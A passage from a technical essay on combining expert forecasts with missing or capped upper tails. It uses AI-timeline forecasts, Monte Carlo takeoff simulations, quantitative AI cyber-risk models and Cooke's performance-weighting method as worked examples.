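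A condition can also remove part of the upper tail without mentioning a date. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task its best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no significant disruption to supply chains. In most futures that break these assumptions, the milestone would come late. Pooling this forecast with an unconditional one therefore also requires the probability that the assumptions hold and a forecast for the case in which they don't.

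### The panel's conditional AGI forecast

The LEAP question on AGI comes with the number needed to undo its condition. If $T$ is the year in which most panellists first agree that AGI exists, then

$$P(T \le t) = P(T < 2100) \times P(T \le t \mid T < 2100).$$

For the median expert, that is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40% by 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and the Forecasting Research Institute puts their conditional median at 2047, which gives about 40% by that year.

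The multiplication is exact for a single forecaster but only approximate for a panel, because the median of the products does not always equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panel members give 50%, 80% and 95% for arrival before 2100. Their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 20%, 50% and 90%, but the published medians don't show who gave which. Four of the six possible pairings are enough to show how the pairing affects the median product.

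| Conditional probability by 2050, from the members who gave 50%, 80% and 95% | Their unconditional probabilities by 2050 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 50%, 90% | 10%, 40%, 86% | 40% | 45% |
| 20%, 90%, 50% | 10%, 72%, 48% | 48% | 43% |
| 50%, 90%, 20% | 25%, 72%, 19% | 25% | 39% |
| 90%, 50%, 20% | 45%, 40%, 19% | 40% | 35% |

All four panels would publish the same two medians, 80% and 50%. The first pairing seems the most natural, since people who are confident that AGI will arrive probably also expect it sooner. If the real panel is like that, its average probability for 2050 may be a little above 40%. But the medians alone are compatible with an average anywhere from almost zero to about 70%.

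The conditional median also gives every panellist equal weight in estimating the date, including those who think the milestone will probably not be reached this century. This resembles renormalising each source before pooling. In the first row of the table, the average of the three conditional probabilities is 53%. If the analyst instead pools the unconditional forecasts and then conditions on arrival, the panellists who think arrival more likely get more weight, and the result is 60%.

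LEAP's organisers usually report medians, but *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses averages for two questions about broad scenarios, because each respondent's probabilities add up to 100% and the medians might not. Averaging also works for turning dates conditional on arrival by 2100 into an unconditional forecast. Anyone with the individual answers can fit a curve to each panellist's conditional dates, multiply it by that panellist's probability of arrival by 2100, and average the results. This gives the linear pool up to 2100, with the average of the panellists' remaining probabilities as the lump beyond it.

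### Keeping the missing probability

If each source reports its probability beyond the limit, the analyst can average those numbers without assuming anything about late dates. The result is exactly what the complete forecasts would have given. For the ministry, the average of 0%, 11% and 44% is 18.5%. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls this the marginalisation property, meaning that an event's pooled probability is the same whether one pools the full distributions or only the sources' probabilities of that event.

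The logarithmic pool lacks this property, so an analyst who has only the lumps can't calculate its probability beyond 50 years.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no pooling formula can have the marginalisation property and also give the same answer whether one pools or updates first. It also reports an objection, made by the statistician Dennis Lindley among others, that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief and so need not behave like one. A ministry that acts on the pooled distribution can't dismiss the conflict so easily. For forecasts with a missing tail, though, marginalisation is the more useful property, because an analyst who keeps the tail's probability as a single lump never renormalises, and so the question of order doesn't arise.

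Sources with different limits are only slightly harder to combine. Suppose A is complete, B stops at 100 years and C stops at 50. For arrival within 80 years, A gives 100% and B gives 95%. C's probability must be between 56%, its value at 50 years, and 100%, so the pooled probability is between 84% and 98%. With C's complete forecast, it would be 88%. Unlike a single interpolated number, the range shows how much the missing dates matter at 80 years.

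Quantile averaging works much worse than linear pooling when a forecast's upper tail is missing. C's forecast stops at 50 years, its 56% quantile. The 56% quantile is 5.5 years for A and 17.4 years for B, so the average is 24 years. C has no higher quantiles to average, so the pooled curve ends there. The linear pool of the same forecasts covers the first 50 years and 81% of the probability.

### Simulation runs that never finish

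Many AI timelines come from Monte Carlo simulations. The program draws thousands of sets of assumptions at random, runs a model forward under each one, and records the year each run reaches the milestone. Every simulation has to stop at some year, and some runs will not have reached the milestone by then.

The choices are the same as for any other limit. Dropping the unfinished runs truncates and renormalises the forecast, recording them at the final year caps it, and recording them as "later than the final year" censors it. Dropping them is the most tempting choice because software often omits missing values automatically, but it is also the most harmful because the unfinished runs are by definition the slow ones.

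Davidson's takeoff model is a useful example of how to report runs that don't finish before an upper limit. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation, coded the model and summarised 10,000 samples of its assumptions. The results, in *Monte Carlo analysis*, give an 89% probability of full economic automation before 2100. The median year is 2043 and the 80% quantile is 2070. The 90% and 99% quantiles fall among the runs that didn't reach full automation before 2100, so the table lists them as "≥ 2100". The forecasts themselves are outdated. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on computing power and algorithms bring the model's medians forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

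Epoch AI's quantiles are clearly censored, which is correct. Dropping the 11% of runs that didn't finish would have moved the median only from 2043 to about 2041, but the 90% quantile from beyond 2100 to about 2070.

It is less clear how the mean treats unfinished runs. The table gives 2051.5 as the mean year of full automation, and a finite mean requires a year for every run it includes. The results don't include a rule for assigning those years, but the quantiles suggest one. Drawing straight lines between them gives a mean of about 2053 if unfinished runs count as 2100, and about 2047 if they are left out. Both estimates are probably a little high, because later quantiles are increasingly far apart and straight lines miss that curvature. The published mean therefore fits much better with counting unfinished runs as 2100. If they were counted that way, the mean without the cap is 2051.5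 or later, or infinite if some runs would never finish.

The same table has a less reliable column, which gives the time from 20% to 100% economic automation as 12.5 years at the 90% quantile and 28 years at the 99% quantile. But 11% of runs never reached 100%, so the calculation must have excluded them or counted them as ending in 2100. These durations are probably too short, because slow transitions are more likely to be unfinished when the simulation ends. An analyst who wants to pool them should treat them as conditional on completion before 2100.

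Lifland and Jurkovic's summary table includes a correction of this kind. They first gave 2050 as the 90th percentile of one overall forecast for the superhuman coder, then changed it to ">2050" four days after publication. With the original entry, an analyst would have put 90% of the probability at or before 2050 and could have fitted a curve through that point. The corrected entry means that less than 90% of the probability falls by 2050, and that the 90th percentile could be any later date.

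An upper end of ">2050" should not be read as "a little after 2050", because it could be much later. One of the two models in the same work, based on benchmarks and the gaps between them and real tasks, originally had ">2050" as its upper end too. After Lifland revised the model in May 2025, its upper end was 2095. The revision also moved the median by about 15 months, so 2095 is not simply the number behind the original entry.

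### Rebuilding the tail

The lump is enough for the ministry to choose between a ten-year lease and a building, but the ministry's expected bill depends on dates beyond 50 years. To estimate that bill, the analyst has to make an assumption about those dates.

The slope of the pooled forecast at the limit is a reasonable starting point for estimating the tail. Just before 50 years, the pooled probability of arrival is growing by 0.30 percentage points a year and 18.5% remains, so the yearly growth is about 1.6% of the remaining probability. An analyst might assume that this 1.6% rate stays constant, which gives an exponential tail, or that it falls in inverse proportion to the date, which gives a power law with a tail exponent of 0.82. Both tails join the known part of the curve smoothly.

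In this example the complete forecasts are known, so the guesses can be checked. The last row of the table shows a third guess, which puts half of the lump on "never" and gives the rest a power-law tail with the same slope at 50 years.

| Tail beyond 50 years | 90% quantile (years) | Beyond 100 years | Beyond 500 years | Mean (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete forecasts | 100 | 10.0% | 1.5% | 51.3 |
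| Constant yearly rate | 87 | 8.1% | 0.01% | 31 |
| Power law | 106 | 10.5% | 2.8% | infinite |
| Power law, half of the lump on "never" | 231 | 12.2% | 9.5% | infinite |

The first two guesses do well up to about 100 years. By 500 years, they differ by a factor of more than 200, and neither gives a usable mean. The slope at the limit contains some information about the next few decades but very little about the next few centuries. The share assigned to "never" matters even more, because it more than doubles the 90% quantile. It can't be inferred from the first 50 years of the curve, so the forecasters have to supply it.

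Modellers sometimes use judgement to adjust the upper tail of a forecast, even when their simulation produces one. The AI Futures Project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but it warns that longer extrapolations are more likely to diverge from reality and that it would not confidently extend its main trend for thirty years. Eli Lifland therefore adjusted his results by hand, moving his median for the full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, leaving a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

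These adjustments are large in the tail. Measured from the end of 2025, when the forecasts appeared, Lifland's 90% quantile went from about seven times his median wait to about nine times. A log-logistic curve fitted to the two points has an infinite mean once that ratio reaches nine. He justified the change chiefly by citing unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data, which support a later tail but not the specific year 2085.

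An analyst who rebuilds a tail should report the total probability beyond the limit as the sources' forecast, and the way it is spread over later dates as the analyst's own assumption. If the decision changes depending on whether the analyst assumes a constant rate or a power law, it would be useful to ask the sources for one more number, such as the probability of arrival within 200 years.

### What "never" does under each rule

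Part of the lump may be probability assigned to "never", and the pooling rules treat that part very differently. If C gives "never" 20% and the other sources give it zero, its pooled probability is 6.7%, 20% or zero, depending on the rule. The results are less extreme when every source gives "never" some probability. Suppose A gives it 1%, B 5% and C 20%, and the rest of each forecast keeps the same shape.

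| Rule | Pooled probability of "never" | If A gives 0% instead of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Quantile averaging | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric quantile averaging | 20% | 20% |
| Median of the CDFs | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 7.7% | 0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 0% |

Both forms of quantile averaging again give the most sceptical source's figure, and the median of the CDFs gives the middle one. Of the rules here, only the linear pool counts every source's answer in proportion to its weight.

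The logarithmic pool's 7.7% for "never" depends partly on how much A, B and C disagree about dates. Few dates have a high density under all three, so the geometric mean of their densities adds up to only 61% before rescaling. "Never" is a single outcome, so disagreement about dates does not reduce its probability, and its share rises when the pool is rescaled to 100%. If the sources disagreed more about the date, the pool would give "never" a higher probability, even if each source's own probability of "never" stayed the same. If A rounds its 1% for "never" down to zero, the pool's probability of "never" also becomes zero.

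Leaving out "never" before pooling also renormalises each source. It keeps the weights equal and gives a forecast of when the milestone will arrive, if it ever does. Pooling first and then assuming that the milestone will arrive gives A 36% of the weight, B 35% and C 29%. This shift is much smaller than the one caused by the 50-year limit, because C puts only 20% on "never" but 44% beyond 50 years.

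When the answers are 1%, 5% and 20%, the ministry's expected bill is infinite under all six rules, unless the monitoring office has a fixed closing date.

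## Replacing an unbounded distribution with a bounded one

If the law closes the monitoring office after 50 years, whether or not the milestone has arrived, the office can cost at most 50 million. Counting every longer wait as 50 years then gives the correct expected cost, which is 19.7 million for the equally weighted linear pool. This limit applies only to the office's cost and leaves the forecasts of when the milestone will arrive unchanged.

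Analysts often impose a maximum, such as a latest date or largest loss, that the experts did not give and no fact supports. They do this by capping the values or by fitting a bounded distribution. The result can closely match the original distribution up to the experts' highest answers and still have a very different mean.

### Reasons for a maximum

The most obvious reason to bound a distribution is to avoid an infinite mean, which makes an expected cost useless for budgeting. Bounding also makes simulations converge faster. The average of 1,000 random draws from Source C typically misses the true mean of 123 years by about 11 years, because a few very late dates dominate it. With a cap at 50 years, the typical error falls to 0.6 years, but the simulation then estimates the capped distribution's mean of 33 years instead of the true mean.

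Some quantities have a maximum. For example, a security product can't block more than 100% of attacks. Others have a limit too high to be a useful bound. A cyberattack can't destroy more than the world's wealth, but no expert's answers come near that figure.

Analysts also distrust extreme answers. Capping answers at 1,000 years in a survey of 500 people prevents any single answer from adding more than two years to the mean, but it also replaces the answer of anyone who meant "never".

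### How a cap determines the mean

For a quantity $X$ that can't be negative, the mean with a cap at $L$ is the area under the tail probability up to $L$:

$$E[\min(X, L)] = \int_0^L P(X > x)\,dx.$$

Raising the cap by one year therefore adds $P(X > L)$ years to the mean. For C, 44% of the probability lies beyond 50 years, so raising the cap from 50 to 51 years adds 0.44 years to the mean.

| Cap (years) | Mean of C (years) | Mean of the equal pool (years) | Added to C's mean by one more year of cap |
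|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 33 | 19.7 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 70 | 33.3 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 107 | 46.0 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 123 | 51.1 | 0.0001 |
| None | 123 | 51.3 | |

The medians stay at 40 years for C and 11.3 years for the pool in every row. The pooled mean depends on the cap almost entirely because of C, which accounts for 30 of the 32 years that a 50-year cap removes.

C's mean does eventually stop depending on the cap, but only at a cap of several thousand years. An infinite mean never does.

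### The range in the classical model

Cooke's classical model, a widely used method for combining expert judgements, weights experts by their answers to test questions. *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* (Cooke and Goossens) reviews 45 expert panels that applied it. Experts usually give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for each quantity. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains that the analyst then builds a distribution that adds as little information as possible to those three numbers. A fitted lognormal or gamma would add more information, which the expert might not agree with.

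In the simplest version, the analyst spreads the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles. That works for the two middle intervals, but the last 5% has no upper end, so the method has to supply one. If $\ell$ is the lowest 5% quantile that any expert gives and $h$ the highest 95% quantile, the usual rule extends the range by 10% on each side:

$$\bigl[\,\ell - 0.1\,(h-\ell),\;\; h + 0.1\,(h-\ell)\,\bigr].$$

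All the experts share this range. The ministry's sources have 95% quantiles of 13.4, 78 and 472 years, and the lowest 5% quantile is A's, at 1.9 years. The distance from 1.9 to 472 is 470 years, and adding 10% of that to 472 puts the upper end at 519 years. Subtracting the same amount from 1.9 gives a negative lower end, which the analyst would raise to zero.

The rule puts the last 5% of C's probability between 472 and 519 years, within 10% of the highest value that C gave. In C's actual forecast, 88% of that 5% lies beyond 519 years. The rule therefore puts C's 99% quantile at 509 years instead of 1,311.

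One might expect the means to fall as well, but most of them rise:

| Mean (years) | A | B | C | Equal pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecasts | 6.0 | 24.7 | 123 | 51.3 |
| Range rule, probability spread evenly over years | 19.0 | 39.9 | 150 | 69.5 |
| Range rule, spread evenly over the logarithm of years | 15.1 | 36.3 | 117 | 56.2 |

A's mean triples because the shared range spreads A's last 5% between 13 and 519 years, far beyond anything A's author had in mind. C's mean has two errors in opposite directions. The last 5% contributes 25 years, down from 54. But an even spread between 40 and 472 years puts too much probability on the later dates, which raises that interval's contribution from 61 years to 115.

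Using logarithms, as in the last row, suits waiting times better and moves the upper end to 820 years. The analyst is free to do this. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, about a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, notes that the user supplies the background distribution against which the method measures how informative an expert is. It also lists the measure's insensitivity to the tails as an advantage. This makes sense for scoring experts, since an arbitrary end point shouldn't affect anyone's score much, but it also means the scores won't show that a tail is missing.

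Doubling the 10% to 20% adds only 1.2 years to C's mean. The choice matters a great deal to someone asking about a wait of 600 years, which has zero probability under either percentage unless the analyst switches to logarithms.

### Stretched beta distributions

A beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, determine where the probability lies. To use it for another quantity, an analyst picks a minimum $a$ and a maximum $b$ and stretches the curve to fit between them. The PERT distribution, which comes from project planning, is a stretched beta with one restriction. If $m$ is the most likely value, the mean must be

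$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}.$$

Specifying the bounded distribution by its minimum $a$, most likely value $m$ and maximum $b$ is convenient because people find it easy to name a most likely value. But the mean is then very sensitive to the maximum. With $a$ and $m$ fixed, raising $b$ by 6 million raises the mean by 1 million.

The analyst can ask for the maximum directly or treat the expert's highest answer as a quantile and fit $b$ numerically. The second approach represents the expert's uncertainty better, but it still limits how far $b$ can be above that quantile. The restriction on the mean forces $\alpha + \beta = 6$. The maximum is furthest from the 95% quantile when the most likely value equals the minimum, so that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 5$. On a range from 0 to 1, the 95% quantile is then $1 - 0.05^{1/5} = 0.45$. For any quantity that can't be negative, the maximum of a PERT is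 therefore at most $1/0.45$, or about 2.2, times its 95% quantile.

Suppose an expert estimates the average damage from one kind of cyberattack. Her best guess is 1 million, her lowest and highest plausible values are 0.4 million and 10 million, and she is 90% confident in that range. Each curve below has its peak at 1 million, its 95% quantile at 10 million, and its 5% quantile near 0.4 million.

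| Damage (millions) | PERT | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 99% quantile | 12.9 | 18.5 | 24.8 |
| Maximum | 20.1 | none | none |
| Chance of more than 25 | 0 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Chance of more than 100 | 0 | 1 in 73,000 | 1 in 1,250 |

The PERT has the highest mean of the three, so a bounded curve doesn't always lower the expected loss. The PERT puts more probability on losses of several million and none on losses above 20 million. A distribution with a heavier tail could still have a higher mean. If the top 5% followed a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.2 from 10 million upwards, the mean would be 6.4 million, and the distribution would fit the expert's answers just as well.

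The distortion is worse for very skewed forecasts. A PERT with the same most likely date (4.2 years) and 95% quantile as C has a mean of 176 years and a median of 137, compared with C's median of 40. It also cuts the chance of arrival within ten years from 18% to 4.5%, whereas a cap would have left the probabilities of those early dates unchanged.

Dropping the restriction on the mean helps with the middle of the curve, but only partly with the tail. If the analyst keeps raising the maximum while holding two quantiles fixed, the stretched beta approaches a gamma distribution, so no choice of maximum gives it a heavy tail.

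### The quantitative AI risk models

Two related papers use these distributions to estimate harm from AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Most of the work took place at the organisation SaferAI. For each kind of attack, the expected yearly loss is

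$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{probability of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

The experts estimate each factor for AI systems of increasing ability. Typically, they estimate what the factor would be if a particular task from a security benchmark were the hardest an attacker's AI could solve. Following the IDEA protocol, each expert gives a best guess, a plausible range, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the range contains the true value. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model answered in the role of five invented experts.

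The analysts fit a bounded distribution to every factor. They use an ordinary beta distribution between 0 and 1 for probabilities, and a PERT distribution for numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and amounts of money. They choose the PERT's minimum and maximum to match the expert's range as closely as possible, without asking the expert for a maximum. If the fit matches an expert's 95% quantile, anything above about 2.2 times that value has zero probability in the model.

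The simulation then picks one expert at random, draws every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies them. After many repetitions, the results form an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' complete loss forecasts. Sampling one expert at a time is a good choice because it keeps each person's high or low estimates together and preserves the disagreement between people.

That disagreement gives the total a long upper tail even though each factor is bounded. In the ransomware scenario, more than three quarters of the losses simulated from the human experts' estimates are below the mean. The hard limit on the total is also looser than the limits on its parts. For one expert, the product of the three unbounded quantities can reach about 11 times the product of their 95% quantiles, and it is already very unlikely that all three would reach their 95% quantiles together. But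 if an expert's real uncertainty about damage had a power-law tail, the expert's total would have one too, and this model would not reproduce it.

### Probabilities and quantities

Murray and colleagues use beta distributions throughout because they wanted a single simple family. They chose the beta because it is the standard starting point for updating an estimated probability with new data, it can be skewed in either direction, and it is bounded, "completely preventing unrealistic or impossible estimates". They mention lognormal and gamma distributions for costs as possible extensions, which they left out to keep the first version simple.

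These reasons are convincing for probabilities. A chance of success can't exceed 100%, so the expert wouldn't dispute the upper bound. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, take a similar approach to the share of attacks that a company's defences stop. They fit a beta distribution to each expert's median and 90% quantile, then pool the distributions linearly. However, Hanea and Nane report that experts asked about very high percentages may give 100% as their 95% quantile, which leaves no room above it for the remaining 5% of probability. Analysts then usually lower the answer by a tiny amount, such as $10^{-8}$.

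The same reasons are much weaker for quantities, such as a number of attackers or a sum of money. The argument about updating applies only to the chance of a yes-or-no event. Preventing impossible values justifies a minimum of zero, but not a maximum of 20 million for someone who said that 10 million was plausible and gave a 5% chance of more. Losses of 25 million are still possible, and the maximum comes only from the curve that the program fitted.

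Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities (attackers, attempts and damage) than about probabilities, and that this disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. They suggest that this may simply be because quantities have no upper bound. If so, an upper bound set by the fitting program hides some of the experts' uncertainty.

In the language-model estimates, the expected loss fell in two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a top-level state group and ransomware attacks on large companies, when attackers gained access to the AI systems of late 2025. According to the researchers, the simulated experts expected unreliable tools to hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the mean further. Under the PERT formula, with a best guess of 1 million and a minimum near zero, reducing only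 the maximum from 20 million to 5 million cuts the mean from 4 million to 1.5 million. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from the narrower ranges and have little to do with AI.

In both papers, the researchers acknowledge another problem with tails, which a different curve wouldn't solve. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the spread from one attack to the next. Suppose 999 attacks cost 1 million each and one costs 5 billion. The average is about 6 million, but an expert thinking of ordinary attacks would answer about 1 million and might give a range that ends well below 6 million. The researchers expect damage per attack to have a heavy tail like this, and say their method probably underestimates the total if so. They recommend modelling extreme losses separately. That seems right, and this problem probably causes more error than the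 PERT's maximum.

If an analyst wants a maximum for a quantity, it is better to ask the experts for one and record why they chose it. The European Food Safety Authority's plant-health panel works roughly this way. In one assessment, defended in *Response to a report published by the Office for Risk Assessment* (Baptista, Berlin and colleagues, 2026), experts built scenarios for the lower and upper limits of how many imported roses carry a pest before judging the median and quartiles. Critics can then challenge the scenario behind a limit. No agreed standard requires this for AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what that is.

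### Testing whether the maximum matters

A bounded substitute is harmless if moving its maximum doesn't change the decision. With a cap, this is easy to test by multiplying the cap by 10, then by 100, and repeating the calculation each time.

The ministry's choice between a lease and a building is the same under any cap above ten years, because it depends on the chance of arrival within ten years, which is 47% in the pool under all such caps. Its budget decision may depend on the cap. Suppose the ministry will open the office only if the expected bill is below 40 million. The expected bill is 20 million with a 50-year cap and 33 million with a 200-year cap, so the office opens. With a 1,000-year cap it is 46 million, so the office doesn't open. The decision changes at a cap of about 420 years. The ministry then has to decide whether it would really pay for an office for that long, which it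 can do from its own plans. If it would close the office after a century, the cap should be 100 years, well below the point where the decision changes.

For stretched betas such as the PERT, the test has to compare the curve with an unbounded, heavy-tailed family fitted to the same answers. Capping a PERT at 100 million does nothing if the curve already stops at 20 million, so a test that only adds a cap would make the curve's maximum look harmless when it isn't.

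In the AI risk models, the effect of replacing the distribution probably depends on which result someone uses. Murray and colleagues report many of their results as ratios, such as the expected loss with AI divided by the expected loss without it. If the experts' ranges have the same shape in both cases, changing the distribution multiplies both means by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio can change when the ranges differ in skew, as they do in the two scenarios with falling losses.

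The choice of distribution most affects statements about the chance of exceeding some loss. The researchers want their method to support such statements because regulators could compare them with a limit. Suppose a regulator tolerates up to a 0.5% chance that the average damage is above 25 million. Given the expert's answers in the damage example, that chance is zero under the PERT, 0.4% under the lognormal and 1% under the log-logistic, so the system would pass under the first two and fail under the third. The regulator would need to ask the expert directly how likely she thinks a figure above 25 million is.

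## Weighting experts and studies that share evidence

A linear pool needs a weight for each source, and the ministry has so far given A, B and C a third each. It could instead favour forecasters with good records, or give less weight to studies that repeat one another. Such changes can affect the upper tail far more than the middle. Here the ministry lowers C's weight and splits the rest equally between A and B:

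| Weight on C | Median (years) | 90% quantile (years) | Beyond 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 11.3 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 9.3 | 67 | 6.6% |
| 10% | 8.3 | 48 | 4.0% |
| 0% | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4% |

Dropping C lowers the median by less than four years but the 90% quantile by 65 years. In the decomposition that Krüger extends, C's own spread accounts for 93% of the equal pool's variance. Lowering C's weight mostly affects the tail, so an analyst who does it should have a reason that concerns the tail.

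### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Good unequal weights are hard to estimate, and bad ones can do worse than equal weights, which need no data. Suppose two forecasters each give a single number, and their errors are independent with variances of 1 and 2. The best weights are two thirds for the first forecaster and one third for the second, which give the average an error variance of 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75. If the analyst misjudges who is better and swaps the best weights, the variance is 1.0. Compared with equal weights, this mistake adds three times as much variance as the best weights remove.

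*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's general point that choosing weights adds uncertainty, which equal weights avoid. Unequal weights are worth using only if the analyst has enough evidence about which experts are better.

### Cooke's performance weights

Cooke's classical model gets that evidence from test questions whose true answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each expert gets two scores.

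The calibration score checks how often the true values fall into the four intervals that the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles mark out. For an accurate expert, the long-run shares $p_k$ are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If $s_k$ are the actual shares over $N$ questions, the score is

$$C = P\!\left(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\sum_k s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}\right).$$

An expert's calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by luck. Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and one true value falls below the expert's 5% quantile, four fall between the 5% quantile and the median, five fall between the median and the 95% quantile, and none falls above the 95% quantile. That expert scores 0.68. An overconfident expert with counts of 2, 3, 2 and 3 in the same intervals scores 0.014.

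The information score measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. If interval $k$ covers a share $r_k$ of the range that all the experts share, the score for one question is

$$I = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k},$$

and the analyst usually averages it over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to $C \times I$, or zero if $C$ is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool itself the best combined score. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* points out that calibration dominates the product because it varies much more between experts. The overconfident expert above would need an information score 49 times as high to match the other one.

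When calibration scores are similar, however, the information score determines the weights, and it penalises long tails. In the most common version of the method, each expert's weight on a question depends on how concentrated their forecast for that question is. Suppose A, B and C have equal calibration scores, and the analyst measures information on a logarithmic scale. Their information scores for the milestone are 0.85, 0.38 and 0.08, so A gets 64% of the weight, B 29% and C 6%. The pool's 90% quantile falls from 100 years to 33, although no test question has shown C to be wrong.

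The calibration score offers little protection, because a true value just above the 95% quantile counts the same as one a hundred times higher. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should also expect an average of only 0.5 true values above that quantile. The method therefore hardly tests the upper tail, which the ministry's expected bill depends on most.

### The validation studies

Most experts are poorly calibrated on test questions, so weighting them by their scores could improve a combined forecast considerably. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recomputed calibration scores for 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75% scored below 0.05.

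*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes two flaws in the early evidence that performance weights help. Cooke and Goossens judged the pooled forecasts by the same product of scores that sets the weights, and on the same questions. Later studies fixed the second flaw by setting the weights on some questions and scoring the pooled forecasts on the rest. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, did this for 33 studies, using 80% of the questions to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of them, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the set to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

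Performance weights won overall because they produced narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was lower than that of equal weights (0.43 versus 0.54), but the gain in information more than made up for this. Someone who cares mainly about the upper tail might not accept that trade-off.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the pools' medians with the true values, which avoids the first flaw. Their benchmark, the plain average of the experts' medians, had a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted one. Performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Replacing the average of medians with the median of an equally weighted linear pool reduced it by about 32%, so the pooling rule mattered more than the weights.

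Critics found weaker evidence for performance weights. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine of the 14, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none across 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives heads 80%, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads half the time. If the weights depend on how well each expert's forecast fits the tosses, they are equal, and the pooled forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the first expert's forecast fits the remaining tosses four times as well as the second's, and the pool gives the removed tail only 32%. A removed head also gets only 32%. The objection is sound,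 but it doesn't show how large the bias was in the real studies. Cooke, who invented the method, is also an author of both favourable studies.

Calleo's simulations are a partly independent check, because they use a scoring rule for quantiles that isn't used to set the weights. With eight experts and 20 test questions, the version with an optimised cut-off put nearly all the weight on one or two experts. Its error on new questions was between 6% lower and 1% higher than with equal weights. Using the plain product of scores, without a cut-off, reduced the error by 16 to 19%. The simulations used bell curves, so they don't settle what happens with long tails.

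Performance weights probably help when the test questions resemble the real ones, but an analyst should be wary of versions that rely on a single expert.

### Test questions for AI

Ideally, nobody knows the answer to a test question when the experts respond, but it becomes known later, as *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* explains. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* adds that test questions should be closely related to the real ones. For AI, an organiser could ask for the best score on a benchmark in a year's time, the computing power of the largest training run, or METR's time horizon at the end of the year. LEAP already asks about the time horizon. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, because the field has few resolved forecasts for checking calibration.

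These questions are easy to score, but they test whether a forecaster understands the current trend, while reaching a distant milestone depends on whether that trend lasts. Suppose two forecasters expect the same progress until 2029, after which one expects it to continue and the other expects it to stall for decades. Their scores on questions that resolve in 2027 can't distinguish them. In LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon, superforecasters and the public similarly nearly agreed about the end of 2026, but not about when the horizon would reach eight hours.

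Holding back some of the test questions doesn't show how well someone forecasts the distant future, because the held-back questions are as near-term as the others. Poor results on near-term questions may be much more informative about long-range forecasts than good results are. For example, if someone's 90% ranges for next year miss half the time, we have a reason to distrust a narrow forecast from them for 2050.

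Test questions about AI are also likely to share causes. One unexpectedly strong model can raise the scores on many benchmarks in the same year, and every forecaster who didn't foresee it will miss on all of them. In a panel on political violence that Calleo studied, 21 test questions about several regions and periods carried about as much information as 11 independent ones (between 8 and 15 under other assumptions). In simulations with strong dependence, the usual calibration score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent questions.

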